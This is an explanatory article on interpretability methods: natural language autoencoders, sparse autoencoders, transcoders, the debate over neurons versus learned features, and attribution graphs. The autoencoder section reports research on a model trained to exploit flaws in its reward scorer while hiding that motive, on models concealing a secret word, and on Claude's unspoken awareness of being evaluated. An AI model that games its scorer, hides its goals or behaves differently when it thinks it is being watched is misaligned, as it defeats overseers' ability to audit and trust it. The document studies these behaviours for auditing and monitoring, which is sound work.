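Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in May 2026. An NLA consists of two copies of the model under study and needs neither a question nor a known answer. Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related method.

The verbalizer writes the description. It receives a fixed prompt that asks it to explain a vector, with the activation inserted in place of a token's embedding, and writes up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads the description and tries to recover the activation. It keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from, followed by a learned linear map. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

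FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction / variance of the activations)

A reconstructor that always outputs the average activation scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The team therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. This brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. Joint training then repeats the following steps.

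1. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation in a batch.
2. The reconstructor turns each description into a vector, and the squared distance from the original activation gives its error.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions with low errors.
4. In parallel, the reconstructor adjusts its weights to reduce its errors on the same descriptions.

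A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing from changing too much during training. By the end, the NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. The reward depends only on reconstruction, so it doesn't directly favor true or readable descriptions.

### Tests of the descriptions

The strongest evidence for NLAs is that they helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In five such transcripts, the NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language Claude would later use, and hardly ever mentioned others. These mentions appeared well before Claude's reply and often before any obvious clue. The descriptions led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect a fault in the training data, which they could check without the NLA. They found prompts that someone had translated into English while leaving the replies in the original language.

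The researchers could also change the model's behavior by editing a description. In one experiment, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Claude usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the activation. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind. The edit mentioned neither odd numbers nor any particular answer, so it can't have worked just by promoting a word. However, the original behavior depended heavily on small details of the setup, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

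The researchers also tested whether Claude knows that it is being evaluated. For each transcript, they read 50 random positions in Claude's response and counted the transcript if any description mentioned an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, reports signs of this awareness in 16 percent of tests for destructive coding and 26 percent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 percent for ordinary use of Claude. The rate exceeded 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those Claude never mentioned an evaluation in its output.

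A verbalizer that only recognized the style of a benchmark question would produce some of the same results. One of the descriptions counted as evidence calls the text's genre "2024 LLM evaluation/benchmark context", which may describe the text rather than anything Claude concluded about its situation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that rewriting the prompts to look more realistic usually lowered the rate, but this also changes the style. Their steering experiment addresses the problem better because it kept the prompts the same. The rate rose when they added a direction that represents being tested and fell when they subtracted it. This shows that the descriptions respond to such a direction in the activations, but it doesn't show that 26 percent is the right figure. They recommend using the rates only for comparisons.

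In an auditing test, AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers. The model had learned about these flaws from documents describing an invented Oxford study. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA identified the hidden motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts, compared with less than 3 percent for agents without one. The NLA's own training text didn't include the documents.

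But the verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had the study in its weights and could have mentioned it without finding it in an activation. An NLA for a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned the scoring flaws, while NLAs for a later layer mentioned only the odd behaviors. This is some evidence that the information came from the activation, because researchers using a different method had already found the concept at the earlier layer and not at later ones. Either source is useful to an auditor, but only information from the activation would show that the model represented the motive at that moment.

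### When a description is a guess

The verbalizer never sees the text, but an activation contains a lot of information about it, and the verbalizer can add details that the activation doesn't contain. Given a passage about Korea's Joseon dynasty, for example, the NLA generated a claim that the text cited the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the dynasty's annals. The theme was right, but the passage didn't mention that work. In the NLA for Opus 4.6, 64 percent of claims about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 28 percent of claims about named people or things and 24 percent about details.

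These figures are for claims about the text, which anyone can check. Claims about what the model is thinking may be more or less accurate, and there is usually nothing to check them against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to themes than to details, and to claims that recur at several neighboring positions, because both were more often true in their tests. They also acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all five of their main benchmarks, so good scores there don't establish that an NLA finds anything a reader of the text couldn't.

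*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) objects to the training criterion. A description succeeds if it contains enough information to pick out the right activation, and a false description can do that. If the verbalizer swapped the words "spider" and "banana" in every description, the reconstructor could learn the code and recover the activations just as well.

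Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes hidden in the wording of the descriptions and found little sign of them. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly. But these tests don't rule out ordinary false statements that help with reconstruction. For example, a description that names the wrong Joseon king still points to the right dynasty. When the team deleted individual claims, removing a true claim reduced reconstruction quality more on average than removing a false one, but removing a false claim related to the text reduced it more than removing an unrelated one.

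Other researchers tested the objection by retraining two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B. One started from Claude's usual descriptions, and the other from descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. Another Claude model then judged how many of the NLAs' claims about the text were true.

| Starting descriptions | FVE before joint training | FVE after | True claims before | True claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
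| Usual | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended up almost equally good at reconstruction, though one made about eleven times as many true claims as the other. Training also made the ordinary NLA less truthful, but it did remove useless additions. When Claude ended every starting description with a call to destroy Carthage, that sentence disappeared within 100 training steps.

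This may be partly because a few correct words can raise the FVE a lot. Even the deliberately false descriptions usually quoted the last token correctly, and an NLA that started from only the final paragraph of the usual descriptions, the one about that token, reached an FVE of 0.67. The exact percentages probably don't apply to Claude, because the study used a small model and far less text than Anthropic did, and Anthropic's NLAs made false claims at a roughly constant rate throughout training. The finding that a high FVE is compatible with mostly false claims still applies, because it concerns the training objective.

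A better test uses information that the describing model can't get from the text. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) worked with models that had learned to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of the altered model and had an NLA describe the difference. The subtraction should remove most of what both models represent about the text and leave what the extra training added. For most of the models, the description contained the secret word.

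*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) argues for judging faithfulness by checking whether each claim is true of the activation and grounded in it, because a single score for a whole description can't separate a correct theme from an invented detail. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tests for specific hidden facts, such as whether the model was misled by a hint or silently made something up. (Mossing also worked on the original NLAs.) Combining activations from several layers and positions, along with other changes, improved the results and reduced false claims. Every score rose early in training, but some fell with longer training, so the NLA with the highest FVE may not be the best auditor.

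### Use in monitoring

NLAs are too slow to describe all of a model's activations. An NLA writes about 500 tokens per activation, so it would need some 5,500 tokens to describe one layer of the eleven-token spider prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full coverage impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. Training also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the joint stage took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 processors.

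Even so, developers have a growing reason to monitor what happens inside their models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team has moved from trying to account for every mechanism in a model to safety work that can help within 6 to 18 months. One concern is that newer models do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out the steps, so a monitor that reads only the written reasoning could miss more.

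Lindsey wrote on December 3, 2026 that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Lindsey also sees a growing need to investigate why models misbehave, and the answer often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. NLAs are better suited to these investigations than to constant monitoring, because an investigator can read a few chosen positions and treat the descriptions as leads. Anthropic's researchers try to confirm an NLA's descriptions with independent methods before fully trusting them.

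## Features and neurons as the units behind a prediction

A description of a whole activation doesn't show which part of it raised the next word's logit. To support a claim like "this feature produced that word", we have to divide the activation into units, measure how active each one is at each token, and work out how much it adds to that logit. The neurons in a model's MLP layers are one ready-made set of units. Since 2023, much of the field has instead used units that a second network learns, because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated meanings. In October and November 2026, several researchers argued that this judgment was largely mistaken.

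### Superposition

The usual explanation for the mixing is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions. A small example has three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is active, at strength 2, the activation is (2, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. The two negative values are interference, and setting negative values to zero removes them.

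If the first two features are both active at strength 2, the activation is (1, 1.73), and the reading for each is 1 instead of 2. If all three are equally active, they cancel out and the activation is zero. This is why superposition requires that few features be active at once. Large models have many more dimensions, so their features can interfere much less. In the 16,384 dimensions of Llama 3.1 405B, two random directions have a typical cosine of about 1/√16,384, or 0.008, so a feature at strength 2 changes the reading of another by only about 0.016.

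A neuron that responds to unrelated things is polysemantic. If a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons have to be polysemantic, but *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that the reverse doesn't follow. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, which lie along (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each neuron responds to both features, even though there are no more features than neurons, and rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees would give each feature its own axis. So the polysemantic neurons that led researchers to learned features are weaker evidence for superposition than they seem.

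### How a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder work

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation h as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-2 small, for example, has about 32,000 features for a residual stream of 768 numbers. At each token, it computes:

strength of feature i: aᵢ = f(kᵢ · h + cᵢ)

reconstruction: ĥ = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + b

error: h − ĥ

The first line is the encoder. Each feature has a read direction kᵢ and an offset cᵢ, and the function f sets most of the results to zero. The simplest choice of f, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. JumpReLU also replaces positive numbers below a learned threshold with zero. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) keeps only the k largest values. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each feature's write direction vᵢ by its strength and adds a constant b.

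The language model's own weights stay fixed while the autoencoder trains on its activations. The loss, as *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes it, combines a reconstruction term with a sparsity term. A common version is

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ · (a₁ + a₂ + …)

where a larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Nothing in this loss asks for features that make sense to people or that the model uses. Researchers hope that they will, on the assumption that the model's own concepts are the cheapest way to describe its activations.

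A transcoder has the same structure as an autoencoder, but it is trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) gives a transcoder feature's activation as the same dot product, offset and ReLU. Because a transcoder feature links a pattern in the input to the layer's response, transcoders are better suited to following a computation from layer to layer than autoencoders, whose features describe what is present at one point in the model.

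### A feature's effect on a word

The direct effect of a feature on a word is direct logit attribution applied to the feature's write direction:

direct effect on token t = aᵢ · (vᵢ · uₜ) / s

This example uses the stream (1, 2) from the earlier two-dimensional model, with the scale s fixed at 1, and a dictionary of three features with b set to zero. Feature 1 has read direction (0, 2) and offset −1, so its activation is 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. Feature 2 has read direction (1, 0) and offset −0.2, so its activation is 0.8. Feature 3 has read direction (1, −1) and no offset, which gives −1, so it is inactive. Features 1 and 2 have write directions (0, 0.5) and (1, 0).

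| Part | Strength | Adds to the stream | Adds to "8" | Adds to "6" | Adds to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 3 | (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | −1.5 | 3 |
| Feature 2 | 0.8 | (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Feature 3 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Error | | (0.2, 0.5) | 0.7 | −0.3 | 1 |
| Sum | | (1, 2) | 3 | −1 | 4 |

Feature 1 supplies three quarters of the margin for "8" over "6". The reconstruction error supplies the rest, although it has about 6 percent of the activation's squared length. So a reconstruction can look accurate but miss much of what decides between two words.

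A feature directly promotes the same words in the same order whenever it fires, and its strength changes only the size of the effects. We can therefore list these words without running the model, by multiplying the feature's write direction by the unembedding matrix. This amounts to applying the logit lens to a single feature.

### What triggers a feature and what it promotes

A feature has a read direction and a write direction, so we can describe it by what triggers it or by what it promotes. In the spider prompt, one feature might fire at "webs" because the text is about spiders. Another, often called a "say 8" feature, might fire at "is" and raise the score of "8", whatever the question was. A claim that a feature produced a word depends on the write direction, but most published labels describe what triggers the feature.

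The standard way to label a feature is to run the model on a large body of text, collect the passages where the feature fires most strongly, and have another language model describe what the passages have in common. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with two others. One uses the words that the feature's write direction promotes under the logit lens. The other turns the feature up on 32 random prompts and uses the words whose logits change most.

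They tested each description in two ways, on thousands of autoencoder features and neurons from four models.

1. A language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to its description and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first group produced the higher average activation.
2. The model under study continued open-ended prompts with the feature turned up, and again with each of two random features turned up. A judge then had to pick out the texts that matched the description. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

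Descriptions based on triggers did better on the first test, and those based on promoted words did better on the second. The largest gaps were 15 to 30 percentage points, but some were much smaller. Combining both sources usually gave the best results on both tests. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the second test is noisy. Success rates reached about 66 percent for features in the residual stream but only 45 to 50 percent for those in MLP layers.

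One feature in their work fires on sentences about business competition and promotes words about war. Its role is clear only if we combine the two descriptions, since it prepares phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The researchers also compared descriptions by hand for 100 features of Gemma 2 2B:

| Relation between the two descriptions | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
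| Different aspects that combine into a fuller account | 23% |
| Promoted words give a broader concept than the triggers | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

This sample includes only features whose descriptions passed both tests. The two descriptions may well disagree more often among features in general.

The difference also matters for steering, in which researchers turn a feature up to change what the model writes. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each feature two scores based on its top words under the logit lens. The input score measures how well these words match the tokens on which the feature fires, and the output score measures how well they match the effect of turning it up. In Gemma 2 models, features with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores had relatively little effect, even when their labels seemed relevant.

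Promoted words can also help find prompts that activate features that never seem to fire. In some Gemma 2 autoencoders, up to 29 percent of features are "dead", meaning no passage in the test corpus activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the promoted and suppressed words to write new prompts, which activated 62 percent of the dead features in the residual stream but only 9 percent of those in MLP layers. Most of these prompts were just a start-of-text marker and a single word. Activations near the start of a text can be unusually large, so this result shows that such features can fire, but not that they have a role in ordinary text.

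### Query Lens

A feature in an early layer has many later layers to act through, so the words along its write direction may reveal little about its effect. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, include these indirect effects. For layers after l, they multiply the feature's write direction by the slopes of each later attention and MLP block:

scores = U · (I + J_last) · … · (I + J_next) · vᵢ

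Here I is the identity matrix and each J is the Jacobian of one block, computed on a reference input. Keeping only the identity matrices gives the logit lens.

In the self-repair example, component c counteracted three quarters of whatever b contributed. If c responds to feature 1 in the same way, J has −0.75 in the position for the second coordinate and zeros elsewhere. The write direction (0, 0.5) becomes (0, 0.125). At strength 3, the feature adds 0.375 to "8" instead of 1.5, and 0.75 to the margin instead of 3.

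Query Lens also works backward from a feature's read direction, using the slopes of the earlier blocks to find which replacements for the current token would most increase the feature's strength. It can therefore list the feature's triggers without searching a corpus.

Lee and colleagues tested the lists, each 25 tokens long, on features from four small models. To check the trigger lists, they collected at least 20 sentences in which the feature fired, took the token with the highest activation in each, and counted how many of those tokens were on the list. To check the lists of promoted words, they turned the feature up after 100 neutral openings such as "Findings show that" and compared the list with the 25 tokens that rose most in rank.

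| Model | Triggers found, logit lens | Triggers found, Query Lens | Promoted tokens found, logit lens | Promoted tokens found, Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.8% | 39.3% | 12.6% | 15.2% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.7% | 21.8% | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.7% | 14.1% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.9% | 21.7% | 8.3% | 9.4% |

The improvement is large for triggers and small for promoted tokens. Turning the feature up and recording which logits changed came within about a point of Query Lens on the Gemma and Qwen models. Even the best list missed most of the promoted tokens. Steering usually makes changes too large for a slope to predict well, which may explain part of the gap.

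The lists also support the distinction between triggers and effects. In all four models, Query Lens's list of triggers contained at most 2 percent of the tokens that the feature promoted, while the list of promoted tokens contained 9 to 26 percent of the triggers. Some of this asymmetry could arise because the method builds the two lists differently.

Lee and colleagues also found that Query Lens produced more coherent lists than the logit lens. For one GPT-2 feature, the logit lens gave "resil", "SCP" and "biologist", while Query Lens gave "forestry", "deforestation" and "WWF". A language model rated how well each list fitted a single theme, from 0 to 10, and the Query Lens lists had higher average ratings in every model. A coherent list can still be wrong, so the tests against the model's behavior are more important.

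### Faults of learned dictionaries

The steering results are good evidence that at least some learned features influence what a model writes. There is also a theoretical argument for using learned features. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describe each neuron as contributing to several features, in ways that depend on the context. If that is right, no label for a neuron could hold in every context, and a dictionary with more units than the layer has neurons could separate the features each neuron combines.

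But learned dictionaries leave out part of the activation. Researchers measure the effect by replacing h with the reconstruction ĥ and checking how much worse the model predicts text. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a single layer usually made a model about as bad as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Tracing a computation through several layers requires several dictionaries, which can make the predictions even worse.

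Bushnaq argued that the usual way of reporting results hides this. An increase in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because the same improvement takes far more compute when loss is already low. Neel Nanda replied that the right curve for converting loss into compute is hard to find, and guessed that autoencoders could still be useful. The estimate is also more than two years old, so it may not apply to newer dictionaries.

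The units also depend on how many features the researcher allows. A small dictionary might have one feature for spiders, while a larger one has separate features for spiders in biology and spiders in horror stories. This is called feature splitting, and it can change which feature seems most important for a word. In the table above, feature 1 adds the most to "8". If a larger dictionary split it into two features that each added 0.75, feature 2 would come first with 0.8, even though the language model was the same.

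*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) shows that feature splitting matters in practice. Across several tasks and steering methods, choosing the features whose activity correlated best with a behavior was not the best way to steer it. Other features with directions similar to that of a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) often steered about as well. A search for a single feature behind a behavior can therefore miss similar features with much the same effect.

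A unit that consistently fires on one kind of input doesn't by itself show that training gave the model a concept. A model with random weights has learned nothing, but its activations still differ from token to token, so an autoencoder trained on them can find a unit that fires on "spider" and almost nothing else. That unit would get a good label. Turning the unit up and seeing whether the model writes about spiders is a better test, since a random model can't.

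Direct effects can be misleading even with a perfect dictionary. Turner and colleagues point out that features have to share the stream's limited dimensions, so the calculated connections between them include interference. For example, two features that are never active together can have a large weight between them. Interference also affects the connections between features and words, because a feature's write direction will overlap by accident with some of the 128,000 unembedding directions. A long list of promoted words may include a few that are there only because of this overlap.

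### The 2026 case for neurons

A neuron needs no training to extract and leaves no reconstruction error, since the contributions of all the neurons add up to the MLP layer's output, apart from any constant offset. In many recent models, a neuron multiplies two readings of the normalized stream x:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (p · x)

The first factor applies the function z · σ(z) to g · x and acts as a gate, which is open when g · x is large and positive. The activation then has the same sign as p · x. If w is the neuron's output vector, a negative activation adds a positive multiple of −w to the stream. Researchers call the positive and negative sides of a neuron its poles, and the poles can have different meanings.

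*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons between neurons and learned features were unfair to neurons. Those comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP's output, after the layer had combined its neurons into a single vector. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations instead and found them to be as sparse a basis as autoencoder features.

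In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes that superposition explains polysemantic neurons. In 2023, Cammarata started a project at OpenAI that found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata now estimates that about 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained.

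Part of the argument comes from image models. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, a closely studied image classifier, were easy to interpret. Cammarata improved the architecture without changing its size or training data, and 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes also remained readable. The smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had neurons for particular kinds of car. If superposition were the main response to a shortage of neurons, the smaller networks should have combined unrelated concepts instead.

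Cammarata attributes most of what still looks like mixing to neurons that extend their role step by step during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final triggers could easily think them arbitrary. Other neurons stop looking mixed when one examines the output. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated roles because the tool analyzed only the preceding text, but the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next.

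Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 percent figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations one includes. The 2023 figure also came from a different model and weaker tools, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure how much neurons themselves have improved.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote, reports more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer of such a model, a router sends every token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts.

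- Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' neuron activations to zero increased the model's loss by only 2.9 percent.
- Most neurons had one computational function or one that was far more important than the others. The researchers identified these functions by tracing which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later neurons used its output.
- Given a neuron's description, a judge could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, compared with random text.
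- When the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from its description, they recovered 73 percent of the damage that such a replacement could repair.
- AI agents could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation result is the most impressive because the simulation uses the description to restore the model's performance. The 95 percent figure comes from an easier test, since a vague topic label may be enough to tell a relevant passage from a random one. The results apply mainly to strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3 percent, which have most of the influence on later layers.

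In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, interpreted each neuron's output vector with the J-lens and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled, and that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of these represented concepts related to the fact.

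A neuron can have unrelated triggers and still affect the next word in the same way. For example, one neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on text about John the Evangelist, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it promotes "John" as the next word. The existing automated description of its triggers doesn't mention the name.

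### The defense of learned features

The John neuron passes one test for having a single meaning and fails another. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several tests that researchers use, including a coherent set of inputs, a short description and a single causal role. These tests sometimes give different results, so a defender of learned features can accept the 1 percent figure and still say that neurons are polysemantic in the inputs that activate them. This polysemanticity matters to anyone who wants to know *why* a neuron raised the score of "John" on a particular prompt. The J-lens may also have missed some of what the neurons wrote, particularly concepts that have no single token.

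*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each model had to keep per token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9 percent. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 per token in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent.

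A person can't read 286,000 neurons to explain one word. Many of them presumably help with predictions at other positions, because the loss covers every position. Oskin found that eight components at the last position can be enough to preserve a predicted token, so the count depends heavily on the test. A dictionary with a few active features still arguably gives a shorter explanation, if the error it leaves is small. A fair comparison would have to allow both methods the same increase in loss.

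inneratom-ai also qualifies Goodfire's sparsity figure. Besides the experts that the router chooses, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has one that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it intact. Counting its neurons, they kept about 18 percent of the active ones rather than 7.8 percent. Ranking all of these neurons together brings the number needed down to 12 percent.

The router's sorting of tokens may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, an expert's neurons seemed selective because they received only the tokens that the router sent them. The neurons looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

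The choice of text also affects the results. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents Goodfire's results rest on and suggests testing neurons on gibberish, attempts to bypass safety training, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Under the proposed standard, an explanation must predict the model's behavior better than reading the prompt does. Learned dictionaries should have to meet the same standard, since they also depend on their training text.

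Older evidence against neurons is less relevant to this dispute. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons explained the image classifier AlexNet less well than principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most. Cammarata's results suggest that such problems can come from an old architecture, and principal components aren't the features an autoencoder learns.

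The most plausible reconciliation is that neurons and learned features suit different parts of the model. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons. One reason is that compression is more necessary in the stream, where all 36,864 MLP neurons in GPT-2 small's 12 layers write to the same 768 dimensions. Another is that superposition everywhere would produce too much interference. Linsefors also cites a method that breaks MLP weights into components and found fewer active components than there are neurons.

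On this view, neurons are good units for explaining what an MLP layer added to the score of "8", and a learned dictionary is still useful for reading what the residual stream contains. For example, if attention heads copied "spider" to the last position, it might not correspond to any neuron there. This view is a hypothesis about well-trained models close to full capacity, and the evidence so far doesn't settle it.

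Neurons can be compared with other methods on practical tasks without settling what counts as one meaning. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output, then used them to detect harmful text and to steer open models. Steering with these neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods. In detection, the neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

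## Tracing a predicted word back through chains of features

A feature can strongly influence which word a model predicts while adding little to that word's score directly. When a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", a feature for Dallas may contribute mostly by activating a feature for Texas, which then raises the score of "Austin". Direct logit attribution credits only the last step, from the Texas feature to the score. Indirect attribution traces the score further back and gives the Dallas feature a share of the credit for activating the Texas feature.

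*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) traced such chains through transcoder features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach and introduced the attribution graph, which shows the features active on one prompt and the weighted links that lead from them to the predicted token.

### Cross-layer transcoders

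An ordinary transcoder imitates a single MLP layer. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) imitates all of them together. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the output of that MLP layer and every later one:

MLP output at layer l ≈ sum over layers k ≤ l of (write matrix from k to l) · (feature activations at k)

Models often add the same concept to the residual stream repeatedly, and with one transcoder per layer, each repetition becomes a separate feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", such transcoders produced a seven-link chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reduced this chain to features in the first layer.

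Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest versions averaged 88 and 235 active features per token, respectively. The researchers call the model a replacement model when the CLT's output is substituted for that of every MLP layer and attention is left unchanged.

### Building an attribution graph

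The replacement model's errors accumulate from layer to layer, so the graph comes from a corrected version that is valid for only one prompt.

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record which features are active, how much weight each attention head gives to each position, and the normalization scales.
2. At every layer and position, subtract the CLT's reconstruction from the real MLP output, and add the difference back as a fixed error term. The corrected model now has the same activations and logits as the original.
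3. Freeze the attention weights and normalization scales at their recorded values. Each head then copies fixed proportions of what it reads, and the only nonlinear step left is the threshold at which a feature becomes active.
4. Choose a target, such as the logit of "Austin". The target, the active features, the error terms and the embeddings of the prompt's tokens become the nodes of the graph.
5. Compute the links. A link's value is the source's activation times a weight, and the weight adds up every route from the source's write directions to the target's read direction, along the residual stream and through the frozen heads. One backward pass per node gives all the links that lead into it.
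6. Remove the nodes and links that matter least.

Everything between two features is now linear, so the links into a feature add up to its strength before the threshold, apart from constant offsets. The links into the logit add up to its value in the same way.

For the last step, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every link and rescale the links into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the resulting table of links, the influence of each node on every other is

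influence = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A covers direct links, A² covers routes with two links, and so on. They keep the nodes that account for about 80 percent of the influence on the target. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and all but about one in 500 links. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so the researchers group features with similar roles by hand.

### A graph with two routes to one word

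Suppose a graph for "Austin" contains the token Dallas with strength 2, a Texas feature and one error term.

| From | To | Strength of source | Weight | Value of link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Error term | Texas | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Texas | "Austin" | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Dallas | "Austin" | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The Texas feature has strength 3 + 1 = 4, and the logit of "Austin" is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. Dallas supplies three quarters of the Texas feature's strength, so it contributes ¾ × 2 = 1.5 to the logit through Texas. It also contributes 0.5 directly, so Dallas accounts for 2 of the 2.5, mostly through Texas.

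The other 0.5 starts at the error term, which nobody can interpret. Ameisen and colleagues define the replacement score as the share of influence that traces back to the prompt's tokens, which is 80 percent here. A second measure, completeness, gives partial credit for explaining the inputs of important nodes, even if the chain ends in an error term farther back.

As with direct attribution, these shares may not predict the effect of removing a node. If the Texas feature becomes active only when its input exceeds 1.5, removing Dallas leaves it with an input of 1 and switches it off. The logit then falls to 0, rather than the 0.5 predicted from the shares.

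### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used this prompt to test whether Claude 3.5 Haiku works out the state before naming the capital or has memorized that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin".

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals, which the researchers labeled "say a capital". The Texas and "say a capital" features both activate "say Austin" features, which promote the word "Austin". The graph also links the Dallas features directly to "Austin", so a shortcut operates alongside the two-step route through Texas.

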